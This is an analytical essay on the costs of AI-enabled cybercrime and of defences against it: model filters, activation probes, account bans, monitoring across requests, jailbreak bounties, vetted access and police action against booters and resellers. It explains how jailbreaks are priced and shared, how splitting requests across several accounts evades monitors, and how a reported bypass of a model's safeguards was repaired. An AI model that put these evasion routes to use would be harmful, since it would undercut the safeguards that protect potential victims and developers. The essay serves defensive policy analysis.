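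Spam was the most extreme case. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. If other spammers earned at the same rate, spam brought in about $8 million in total, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing it, over 120 times as much.

The imbalance arises because an attacker pays only for the attacks it makes, while defenders pay to protect everyone who might be attacked. In the invented example, the obscure program's flaw was worth $2,000 to a criminal. If each of its 10,000 users spent ten minutes installing a fix, and their time was worth $20 an hour, the fix would cost them about $33,000 in total. Large organisations face the same problem. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that Google lost more than $1 million in working time whenever it restarted its employees' computers for a security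 update. So when AI makes more flaws worth exploiting, defenders' costs rise even if most of those flaws are never exploited.

Defences may be worth the money even when they cost far more than criminals earn. Spammers, for example, might have earned far more without spam filters. To judge the spending, we would need to know how much harm the last dollar prevented, which the ratio of defence costs to criminal earnings doesn't measure. Anderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that society should probably spend less on precautions such as antivirus software and certainly much more on catching criminals. They estimate worldwide spending at $3.4 billion on antivirus software and $400 million on law enforcement, but trust their figures only to the nearest order of magnitude.

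The team repeated the study seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). By then, about half of all property crime took place online, but the overall pattern and the recommendation were much the same.

### Does AI favour attackers?

AI could also reduce the cost of defence, but Chismon thinks defenders can't use it as freely as attackers can. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), he says an attacker's problems are largely technical. Defence often has no clear sign of success, and Martin reports that defenders have to make changes on live systems. A faulty update can cut off employees' remote access, and a badly written firewall rule can stop a business from operating. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

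Errors do much more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker who fails in 1% of attempts loses about 1% of the income, but a company that makes 1,000 automatic changes has ten outages if 1% of them break something. Careful changes made by people go wrong too. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a router upgrade that grounded American flights and an outage at the National Security Agency during another upgrade.

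Chismon suggests that defenders start by using AI for low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judge each further use partly by how much it could affect and how easily someone could reverse it. Even then, models' safeguards can get in the way. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, complains that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams during an attack, while the attackers face no such limits.

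The main reply to Chismon is that defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. A defender has the source code, doesn't have to hide, and may get access to the full hacking abilities that a model's developer withholds from the public. One good fix also stops every attacker who would have used the flaw. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which British officials used frontier models to search the government's public code for unknown flaws. The NCSC's Chichester urges defenders to use the technology to their advantage in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

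Tools such as Metasploit, which automate parts of hacking, caused similar alarm in the 2000s, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. They became standard for both attackers and defenders, and defenders used them to test their own systems. The commentary predicts that AI will follow the same path, with the greatest danger before defenders adapt. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, is less sure. He told Computer Weekly that AI calls into question the old assumption that defenders can normally offset the bad uses of advanced code with good ones.

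The cost to defenders depends heavily on whether AI can fix flaws as well as find them. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* reviews a dispute about this. The security company 1Password tested AI on complex flaws whose fixes involved several parts of a program. Only 26% of the AI's fixes fully fixed the flaw without changing how the program behaved, and about 54% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. 1Password argued that checking so many bad fixes could take a programmer longer than writing a good one.

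According to a later review, some of 1Password's instructions told the AI to make the wrong fix or forbade it to test its work. In that review, 86% of the fixes blocked the exploit 1Password had supplied. But blocking one exploit is much easier than removing the flaw, which an attacker may find another way to use. The true success rate on complex flaws probably lies between the two figures, and simpler flaws should be easier to fix. Even at 86%, a company would want someone to check each fix before installing it, so the cost of finding flaws has fallen faster than the cost of repairing them.

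In September, Martin reported a record rate of fixes without a matching rise in attacks. This is weak evidence that defenders are winning. It is consistent with defenders finding flaws first, but AI-assisted attacks did rise in the autumn, and the tests on Firefox showed that attackers can use a published fix to work out what the flaw was. The record number of fixes also creates a record amount of work for the organisations that have to install them.

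Defenders have the best chance of finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them in software like Chrome, whose maker can afford to search for flaws and updates users' computers automatically. Large projects can pay outside researchers tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a serious flaw, while Carlini and colleagues note that small ones rarely have anyone to report it to. The maker of a program with 10,000 users could run the same search a criminal would, for the same few dollars. But the maker would then have to pay for the repair, while users would bear most of the losses if the flaw were left alone.

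## What do a developer's safeguards buy for their cost?

The developer of a frontier model pays for safeguards that mostly protect other people. Each safeguard costs money to run or makes the model less useful to honest customers. The main safeguards raise different parts of the cost of an attack, so they fail in different ways.

| Safeguard | Effect on the attacker | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
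| Filters on inputs and outputs | Higher discovery cost, worse answers | Computing, wrongly refused requests | Someone shares a jailbreak |
| Monitors of internal signals | Higher discovery cost | False alarms on honest science | Attacks unlike the training examples |
| Identity checks | Higher cost per account | Delay, privacy, excluded users | Stolen or borrowed identities |
| Account bans | Higher cost per use and expected punishment | Staff time, wrongly banned users | Resellers, undetected misuse |
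| Monitoring across requests | Higher cost per use and expected punishment | Stored customer data | Requests spread over many accounts |
| Fast repair | Fewer people to share the discovery cost | Staff on call, more false alarms | New variants of the jailbreak |

### Filters

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two smaller AI models, one to check each request and one to check the answer as the main model wrote it. They generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, so Anthropic could cover a new danger by editing the list. In automated tests, a model with these filters refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse another 0.38% of users' requests.

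The paper also reports that participants in a bounty programme spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype. None of them got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more honest requests than the later system, to which the 0.38% applies.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in this design. One filter checked only the request and the other only the answer, so both could miss harm that was obvious from the two together. The new design examines the whole exchange. To save money, it runs a cheap check on all traffic and sends only the most suspicious 5.5% to a more expensive filter.

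| | Earlier filters | Production version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost (earlier filters = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |
| Users' requests refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Red-team attempts | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Jailbreaks that answered at least six of eight questions | 13 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks that answered all eight | 4 | 0 |

If the earlier filters cost about as much as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new ones add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. That saving is better established than the gain in robustness. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new version without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for an intermediate version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

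Filters can also make the jailbreaks that get through less useful to attackers. Two attacks on the earlier filters disguised the conversation, which cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Developers can't count on this effect, because the best jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested hardly reduced performance.

### Monitors of internal signals

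The first check in the new system is a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

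On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a much more expensive filter. The probe and the filter made different mistakes, so they worked better together than separately. However, the probe raised more false alarms on honest scientific questions. Recorded attacks are also an easier test than attackers who can adapt, and the 1,736 hours of live attacks tested the probe and filter only in combination.

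Timm and colleagues recommend that developers use both kinds of monitor. At these prices, computing costs can't explain why some leading models are so easy to jailbreak. Skilled staff may cost more. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams.

### Why filters for hacking cost more

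Filters for hacking block many more legitimate requests than filters for weapons, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Claude Fable 5's filters activate in under 5% of sessions, and that Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, then answers. These filters cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking. The 5% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because it is a share of sessions.

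The 5% includes correct alarms, so the rate of false alarms must be lower. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US treated the 5% as the rate of false alarms and said that his team's legitimate security requests triggered the filters much more often. People who work in security could easily see a far higher rate, because the 5% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security.

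Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then unlock only requests within the margin, so the attacker gains little. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so honest users get more refusals in exchange for the extra protection.

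### Bans and identity checks

A filter mainly makes jailbreaks harder to find, so a single shared jailbreak can remove its protection. If the developer also bans accounts, each banned attacker loses an account, even one who used a jailbreak someone else found.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that first suspends an account that keeps making suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans the account. The developer also tests how long a banned user needs to get a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the testers can't use.

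In money, the expected cost of bans is

r × b × A

where r is the number of requests an attack needs, b is the chance that a request leads to a ban, and A is the price of a replacement account. With invented values for b and A, an attack that needs 84 requests would cost the following.

| Situation | Chance of a ban per request | Price of a new account | Expected cost of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter detects misuse, attacker must pass an identity check | 5% | $100 | $420 |
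| Same, but attacker buys accounts from a reseller | 5% | $5 | $21 |
| Jailbreak fools the filter, attacker must pass an identity check | 1% | $100 | $84 |
| Jailbreak fools the filter, attacker uses a reseller | 1% | $5 | $4 |

Bans depend partly on filters, because a developer that relies on a filter to detect misuse won't ban someone whose jailbreak gets past it unless a later review catches them. Resellers weaken both safeguards by passing the identity check on the buyer's behalf and by selling cheap accounts, which let people search for new jailbreaks without worrying about bans. A reseller may also mix many customers' requests in one account, which makes it harder to see what any one customer is doing.

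In June 2026, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Stricter identity checks could have kept the models available to Americans, but such checks require honest users to hand over identity documents, and people without acceptable documents lose access.

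### Monitoring across many requests

A filter that judges each exchange separately can miss a dangerous project made up of harmless-looking questions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and well-guarded models usually refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and spreading the work over several innocuous requests raised it to 50.6%.

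On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less, conventional jailbreaks worked slightly better than spreading the work. So as developers improve their filters, attackers have more reason to spread out their requests. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test had only 50 questions, an attacker can guess some answers, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if three AI models agreed on it.

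Brown and colleagues suggest that developers keep a record of each user's requests and block the user when the requests together give enough evidence of misuse. They found this approach promising, but it works only if the user keeps the same account. Suppose a monitor needs more than 12 related requests from one account to recognise a project. An attacker who needs 84 requests could avoid detection by splitting them evenly across seven accounts. Those accounts would cost $700 at $100 each, but only $35 from the reseller in the table. Monitoring is therefore much more effective when accounts are hard to get.

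It also requires the developer to store customers' data. Anthropic keeps data from Fable customers for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this harms its relations with them. SC Media quotes a warning that organisations in regulated industries need to check whether the policy fits their legal obligations. Some attacks also take longer than 30 days. In a project lasting several months, the early records would be deleted before the project ended, unless the developer kept suspicious conversations for longer.

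### What a repair costs

The June export controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. By 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more legitimate coding and debugging requests than before.

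This repair probably prevented very little harm. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, so an attacker didn't need to jailbreak Fable 5 for it. The repair's main benefit may have been helping to get the export controls lifted.

Eighteen days is much longer than the 24-hour updates in Clymer and colleagues' scheme, but they included a joint review of the evidence with the government, so the technical work may have been quicker. Anthropic now plans to have staff watch for reports around the clock and to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the most serious kind of jailbreak. Each repair may add some false alarms, so a developer that has to fix many minor jailbreaks could gradually make its model much less useful.

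### Paying for jailbreaks

A developer can also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks before attackers do. Sharma and colleagues' programme paid up to $15,000. Later in 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But its channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, a newer model, pays nothing, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026).

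Whether $25,000 is generous depends on how hard the model is to break.

| Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Amount | $25,000 reward compared with this cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, average in FAR.AI's search | $58 | About 430 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, average in FAR.AI's search | $278 | About 90 times |
| Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's lower bound | Over $14,200 | Less than 1.8 times |
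| 100 hours of work, the time one red-teamer needed against an intermediate Anthropic filter | $10,000 | 2.5 times |
| 1,736 hours of work on Anthropic's 2026 filters, with none found | $173,600 | About one seventh |

The last two rows value labour at $100 an hour. If someone had found a universal jailbreak after those 1,736 hours, a $25,000 reward would have come to about $14 an hour across the group. Programmes may also pay for partial success, and some people take part for the challenge or the reputation. But as safeguards improve, a fixed reward becomes less attractive to the experts whose help the developer needs most.

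A large bounty could become too expensive if a model is easy to break. FAR.AI's expert built 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and paying $25,000 for each would cost about $9.6 million. No developer would pay for every near-duplicate, but a developer would still do better to block the obvious attacks before offering rewards.

As in Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the developer can also buy jailbreaks on the black market once a novice could afford them. This could be cheap if many customers split the cost of finding the jailbreak. In the invented example where 100 people share a $14,000 discovery, each copy costs $140. The developer can buy a copy at that price, find the weakness it exploits and block it for everyone. A seller who expects this will raise the price or sell only to trusted customers, either of which makes it harder for novices to buy.

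The proposal has some obvious problems. The seller may cheat the developer, paying criminals may be illegal, and a seller who knows the developer is buying has a reason to find another jailbreak. The developer could limit that incentive by paying only the ordinary price of a copy, since paying the full $14,000 each time would make it the best customer in the market.

### Why many jailbreaks go unreported

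Even a good bounty doesn't help with jailbreaks that its rules exclude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply for a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies then graded the reports themselves, using criteria the researchers couldn't see.

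Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's users could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain how they had obtained it.

The non-disclosure agreements stop people from publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the agreements still apply after the fix and don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. As a result, attackers may be freer to share a jailbreak than the people who want to fix it. Some researchers refuse to sign, and some publish their jailbreaks instead.

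Developers also have reasons not to want reports. A confirmed universal jailbreak is bad publicity, and a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the company later. Google argues instead that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines and don't suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

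They want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once and pay rewards from a shared fund. They would base it on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. A clearinghouse would help most with jailbreaks that transfer between models, but its collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for attackers.

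### Vetted access for security professionals

Fable 5's filters are meant to block exploit development and penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. Anthropic says penetration testing differs from crime in who does it and with what authorisation. A filter can't reliably determine either from a request.

Developers' main answer in 2026 has been to vet security professionals and give them less restricted models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two levels of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work. Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer cyber safeguards, raised this only to 2%, so nearly all the refusals must have come from the model's own training. Daybreak Red offers a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which responded to 95%. In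 November, OpenAI added a more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company trained this model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
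| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Vetting works if it is much easier for an honest applicant to pass than for an attacker. An established security firm can get Red Team Access by showing an accreditation it already has. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, have at least two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. A criminal who set up a fake company to meet these conditions would have to wait a year. Open-weight models currently lag behind guarded ones in hacking by less than that, so he might no longer need the guarded model by the time he qualified.

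Stealing an approved user's account would be quicker. For advanced hacking requests, an account that gets answers 95% of the time may be worth more than a jailbreak, so vetted access creates a new target. Anthropic tries to protect these accounts with requirements such as stronger log-in security and, for the two higher levels, background checks and devices that the organisation controls. The limits on users also leave fewer accounts to steal, but they restrict large security teams too.

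The vetting also excludes some honest people. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but can't apply for the level that covers exploit development. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data, and a security firm needs separate approval to use the models for client work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had by then given to more than 200 companies and governments. Lobbying is easier for a large company than for a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software.

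Both developers have put money towards this problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Subsidies make the models affordable to more defenders, but an organisation with no security staff will still need someone to run the model, check what it finds and install the fixes.

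## Does acting against the sellers work?

A reseller loses accounts to bans but can usually get more. Police and companies can also act against the reseller directly by arresting people, seizing websites or cutting off payments. Researchers have measured the effects of such actions in two older illegal markets, one for booters (rented services that flood a target with traffic) and one for goods advertised by spam.

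### Arrests, seizures and warnings

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of action against booters. Its main data came from honeypots, decoy computers that attackers mistake for machines they can exploit, and covered the victims of one common type of booter attack. The researchers fitted a regression to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and seasonal patterns. They then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the prediction and matched those periods to events. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar regression to study two later waves of seizures.

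| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Rough share of a year's attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Sentencing over vDOS, a large booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | 1.4% |
| Seizure of Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | 6.2% |
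| FBI seizes 15 domains, three operators arrested (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |
| Seizure of 48 booters (December 2022) | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 2–5% |
| Seizure of 11 booters (May 2023) | Not significant | – | – |

The last column multiplies the fall by the fraction of the year it lasted, assuming attacks were spread evenly over the year. Even the most effective action prevented less than a tenth of a year's attacks. It was also one of the simplest, as HackForums' owner closed the section after a phone call from an FBI agent. The closure made booters harder to find and removed a place where customers compared them.

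Collier and colleagues looked for dips in attacks first and then matched them to events, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Their timeline has 12 arrests, seizures, sentences and closures in the period, and only five coincided with a dip. Some events also overlapped, such as an international operation in December 2016 that led to 34 arrests, mostly of young customers, during the 13-week dip credited to the closure on HackForums. The eight-week dip after the Mirai sentencing ended at about the time of the FBI's operation, so attacks were probably already low when the FBI acted. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, although the largest fall in the table followed one.

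Differences between countries make it less likely that attacks fell by coincidence. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but not in Russia, where operators had less to fear from extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in retaliation against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Warnings to customers seemed to work well for their price. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew slightly faster than before. Collier and colleagues think the adverts deterred new customers who had believed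 that booters were more or less legal. Growth resumed within a few months of the campaign's end, and similar adverts in other European countries had mixed, short-lived effects.

### Why the booters came back

In December 2022, police seizures took 48 booters offline, about half of all those working. Vu and colleagues, who had helped the police choose targets, found that 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. The median time from registering a new domain to reopening fell from eight hours to two.

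Booters could easily replace their domain names, but those that returned after the first wave had 80–90% fewer visits than before. The number of attacks still recovered, because new booters opened and the two largest, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both waves.

The first wave of seizures may have reduced attacks by less than the headline figure of 20–40%. Regressions that allow for season and trend give reductions of 13% to 43% across four datasets. But attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, and two of the four datasets show a significant drop the year before, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

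Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned. One owner advertised his source code for sale, and another looked for freelance programming work. In their slides for *Booting the booters*, Collier and colleagues advise police to target the people who manage the servers, because the work needs some skill but is tedious and has little status. These people may be harder to replace than a website.

The NCA also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. These sites had about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive after a week. But *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research, explains that their larger purpose was to make customers worry that the next booter might belong to the police. The same tactic could make the market for jailbreaks less trustworthy. In the invented example of a shared $14,000 jailbreak, buyers gave up when half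 of the sellers were cheats. Police posing as sellers could help bring the share of cheats up to half, and they would also raise the expected punishment, s.

Police continue to act against the sellers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in April 2026 police gained access to databases of more than 3 million user accounts and were sending warnings to the customers they had identified. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) describes the seizure in September of a booter with a reported 550,000 users, which had already lost a domain in 2022. American prosecutors have seized more than 100 domains in eight years but charged only 12 people, so an operator is much more likely to lose a website than to face trial. Some operators start again after a seizure. The U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown* reports that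 several operators arrested in Poland had run sites seized in earlier operations.

*'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the number of such attacks has been falling, partly because of police action, but that attacks have become more intense. This could mean that casual customers are leaving while more capable attackers remain. Vu and colleagues argue that such a shift, from a mass-market crime to a problem of skilled individuals, would be a significant win.

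### Cutting off payment

Spammers could replace websites as easily as booters could, but they also needed banks. Savage (2013) describes the Click Trajectories project, in which researchers looked for the supplier whose loss would hurt a spam business most. Between August and October 2010, they collected 968 million web addresses, mostly from spam, and made hundreds of purchases to see which companies handled each stage of a sale. Three banks processed payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam.

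*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why those banks were so hard to replace. A spammer could buy a new domain within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank could take weeks. Banks also commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's income for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a seller who broke the rules could lose all the money held. A business with sales of $500,000 a month could have $300,000 at stake after six months.

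In late 2011, companies whose products were being counterfeited began to use this weakness. They or their investigators bought the fakes and complained to the card network, which could trace the seller's bank. Krebs on Security (2012) reports that the network then warned the bank that it could be fined, and the bank investigated the seller.

McCoy and colleagues measured the results by trying to buy from 40 networks that sold medicines or pirated software through spam and other abusive advertising. They made 676 attempts over two years and obtained records of about 170 complaints. One software maker's systematic campaign ended most card sales of pirated software. Complaints about medicines were less thorough and did less damage. Some pharmacy networks closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, but many found new banks.

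The complaints may not explain the whole effect. A Latvian bank that served several software sellers collapsed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons. Sellers also learned to recognise the researchers' purchases, so some orders were refused for reasons other than payment problems. Still, the campaign had advantages that most booter seizures lacked. The banks were lawful businesses that could lose far more in fines than they earned from spammers, and the software maker had a commercial reason to keep complaining.

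Payment problems can also drive away customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS lost most of these customers over an inconvenience that an experienced criminal would hardly notice, though some may have gone to another booter. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until its operators were arrested. The effect would probably be smaller now that more people know how to use cryptocurrency.

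### What resellers of AI access depend on

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a reselling group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group got into its AI services with login details that customers had exposed online, then sold access with instructions for producing harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A Virginia court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

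Microsoft says that the seizure disrupted the service and that members began to blame one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. The lawsuit evidently frightened some of the suppliers. But the booter studies suggest that where the customers went matters more, and the suppliers' reactions aren't evidence of that.

A reseller of jailbroken access needs four main things, and some are much easier to cut off than others.

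| What the reseller needs | How easily can the reseller replace it? | Who can cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Working accounts | Easily, while stolen or fake accounts are cheap | Developers, and police who act against password thieves |
| A way to take payment | With difficulty for cards, easily for cryptocurrency | Banks and card networks |
| Resale software | Very easily, by copying it | Hardly anyone, once copies have spread |
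| Skill at finding jailbreaks | Slowly for well-guarded models | Police, but existing jailbreaks still work until the developer fixes them |

Accounts are the most promising target because every customer's request has to pass through one. An experiment on Twitter suggests that a purge soon loses some of its effect. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers and used them to build a program that recognised others made in the same way. Immediately after Twitter suspended the accounts the program flagged, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended on delivery. Two weeks later, the figure was 50%.

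If a purge had the same effect on AI accounts that resell for $5, a working account would cost $50 at first and $10 two weeks later. The earlier hypothetical attack needs 84 requests, each with a 5% chance of a ban, so its expected cost of bans would rise from $21 to $210 and then fall to $42. A developer would have to repeat the purge every few weeks to keep the cost high.

Police can reduce the supply of stolen accounts by acting against infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords from infected computers. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an international operation in June 2026 hit an infostealer called StealC, among other malware. Five months later, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reported another operation against StealC, so the first had evidently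 not shut it down. Few of the stolen passwords may have been for AI services, and recovering a password protects an account only if its owner then changes it.

Blocking payments is less promising here than it was against spam. WormGPT's customers paid in cryptocurrency, so its seller did not need a bank. Card companies could still make access less convenient for novices, as PayPal did with booters. A reseller who opens accounts instead of stealing them also has to pay the developer, so the developer can look for many accounts that share a card or billing address.

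Seizing resale software achieves little if the seller or a customer has kept a copy. Arresting someone who finds jailbreaks could matter more, because few people can break the best-guarded models. But an arrest mainly prevents future discoveries, since the discovery cost, F, has already been paid for any jailbreak that person has sold. For an easily broken model like Grok 4.5, even preventing future discoveries would achieve little, because a replacement jailbreak is so cheap.

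### Where the comparison fails

Booters' customers could not easily launch attacks themselves, so closing every booter would have stopped most of those customers. Closing every reseller of Claude or ChatGPT would stop only people who need one of those models and can't get an account another way, because someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't need a reseller. The attackers in autumn 2026 used both cheap open-weight models and resold access, so many of them could probably have switched to open-weight models if the resellers had closed.

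Resellers' customers are also a more mixed group. Many of them only want ordinary access at a lower price, or access they can't otherwise get where they live. Closing a reseller would hurt these people as well as any criminals among its customers. A warning that resold access is illegal might not be true in their country. They might pay more attention to a warning that the reseller may not supply the model it advertises.

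Customers who want to do serious harm are probably the hardest to deter. Booters' customers were often teenagers annoyed with an opponent in a game, and fewer than 3% of visits to the seized sites came through a proxy that hides the user's location. People like that may stop when they learn that the police are watching, but a warning would probably do less to deter someone who has spent months planning a biological attack and already knows it is illegal.

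Sellers can also move out of reach of American courts. In the first wave of booter seizures, 88% of the domains had been registered through American companies, which could carry out a court order quickly. In the second wave, less than five months later, the share was 69%. Many resellers of AI access already operate from countries that are unlikely to help an American company or court. Developers can still ban these resellers' accounts.

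## Where would the next unit of defensive spending reduce harm most?

Money for defence can go to safeguards, to action against sellers or to hardening, which means making possible victims harder to attack or quicker to recover. The next dollar should go wherever it reduces expected harm most, where

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Safeguards and police action mainly reduce the first two factors. Hardening can reduce an attack's chance of success, as fixing software flaws does, or the damage it causes, as keeping backups does. Because the factors multiply, each defence usually prevents less harm once another is working.

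### Total and marginal benefit

The defence that has prevented the most harm so far may be a poor place to spend the next dollar. In the earlier example with three groups of attackers, a safeguard that took eight weeks to evade reduced successful attacks from 1.90 to 0.55 a year. If each success does $10 million of damage, the safeguard cuts annual harm from $19 million to $5.5 million. That saves $13.5 million a year, an average of about $1.7 million for each week of evasion time.

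However, the first four weeks save about $10.7 million and the next four only $2.8 million. A ninth week would save about $100,000, because it would affect only the five most committed attackers. Everyone else already does no better with the guarded model than without AI. A developer that used the eight-week average to decide whether to add a ninth would overestimate its value about 17-fold.

Suppose the same budget could instead pay for hardening that halves the damage from every successful attack. This would save $9.5 million, whichever model attackers used. It would also halve the $4 million of harm that attackers would do without AI, which no safeguard can prevent. The better choice depends on how many attackers can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards.

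| Attackers who can switch | Safeguard alone saves | Hardening alone saves | Hardening saves if the safeguard is already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $13.5 million | $9.5 million | $2.75 million |
| 30% | $9.45 million | $9.5 million | $4.8 million |
| 80% | $2.7 million | $9.5 million | $8.15 million |
| 100% | $0 | $9.5 million | $9.5 million |

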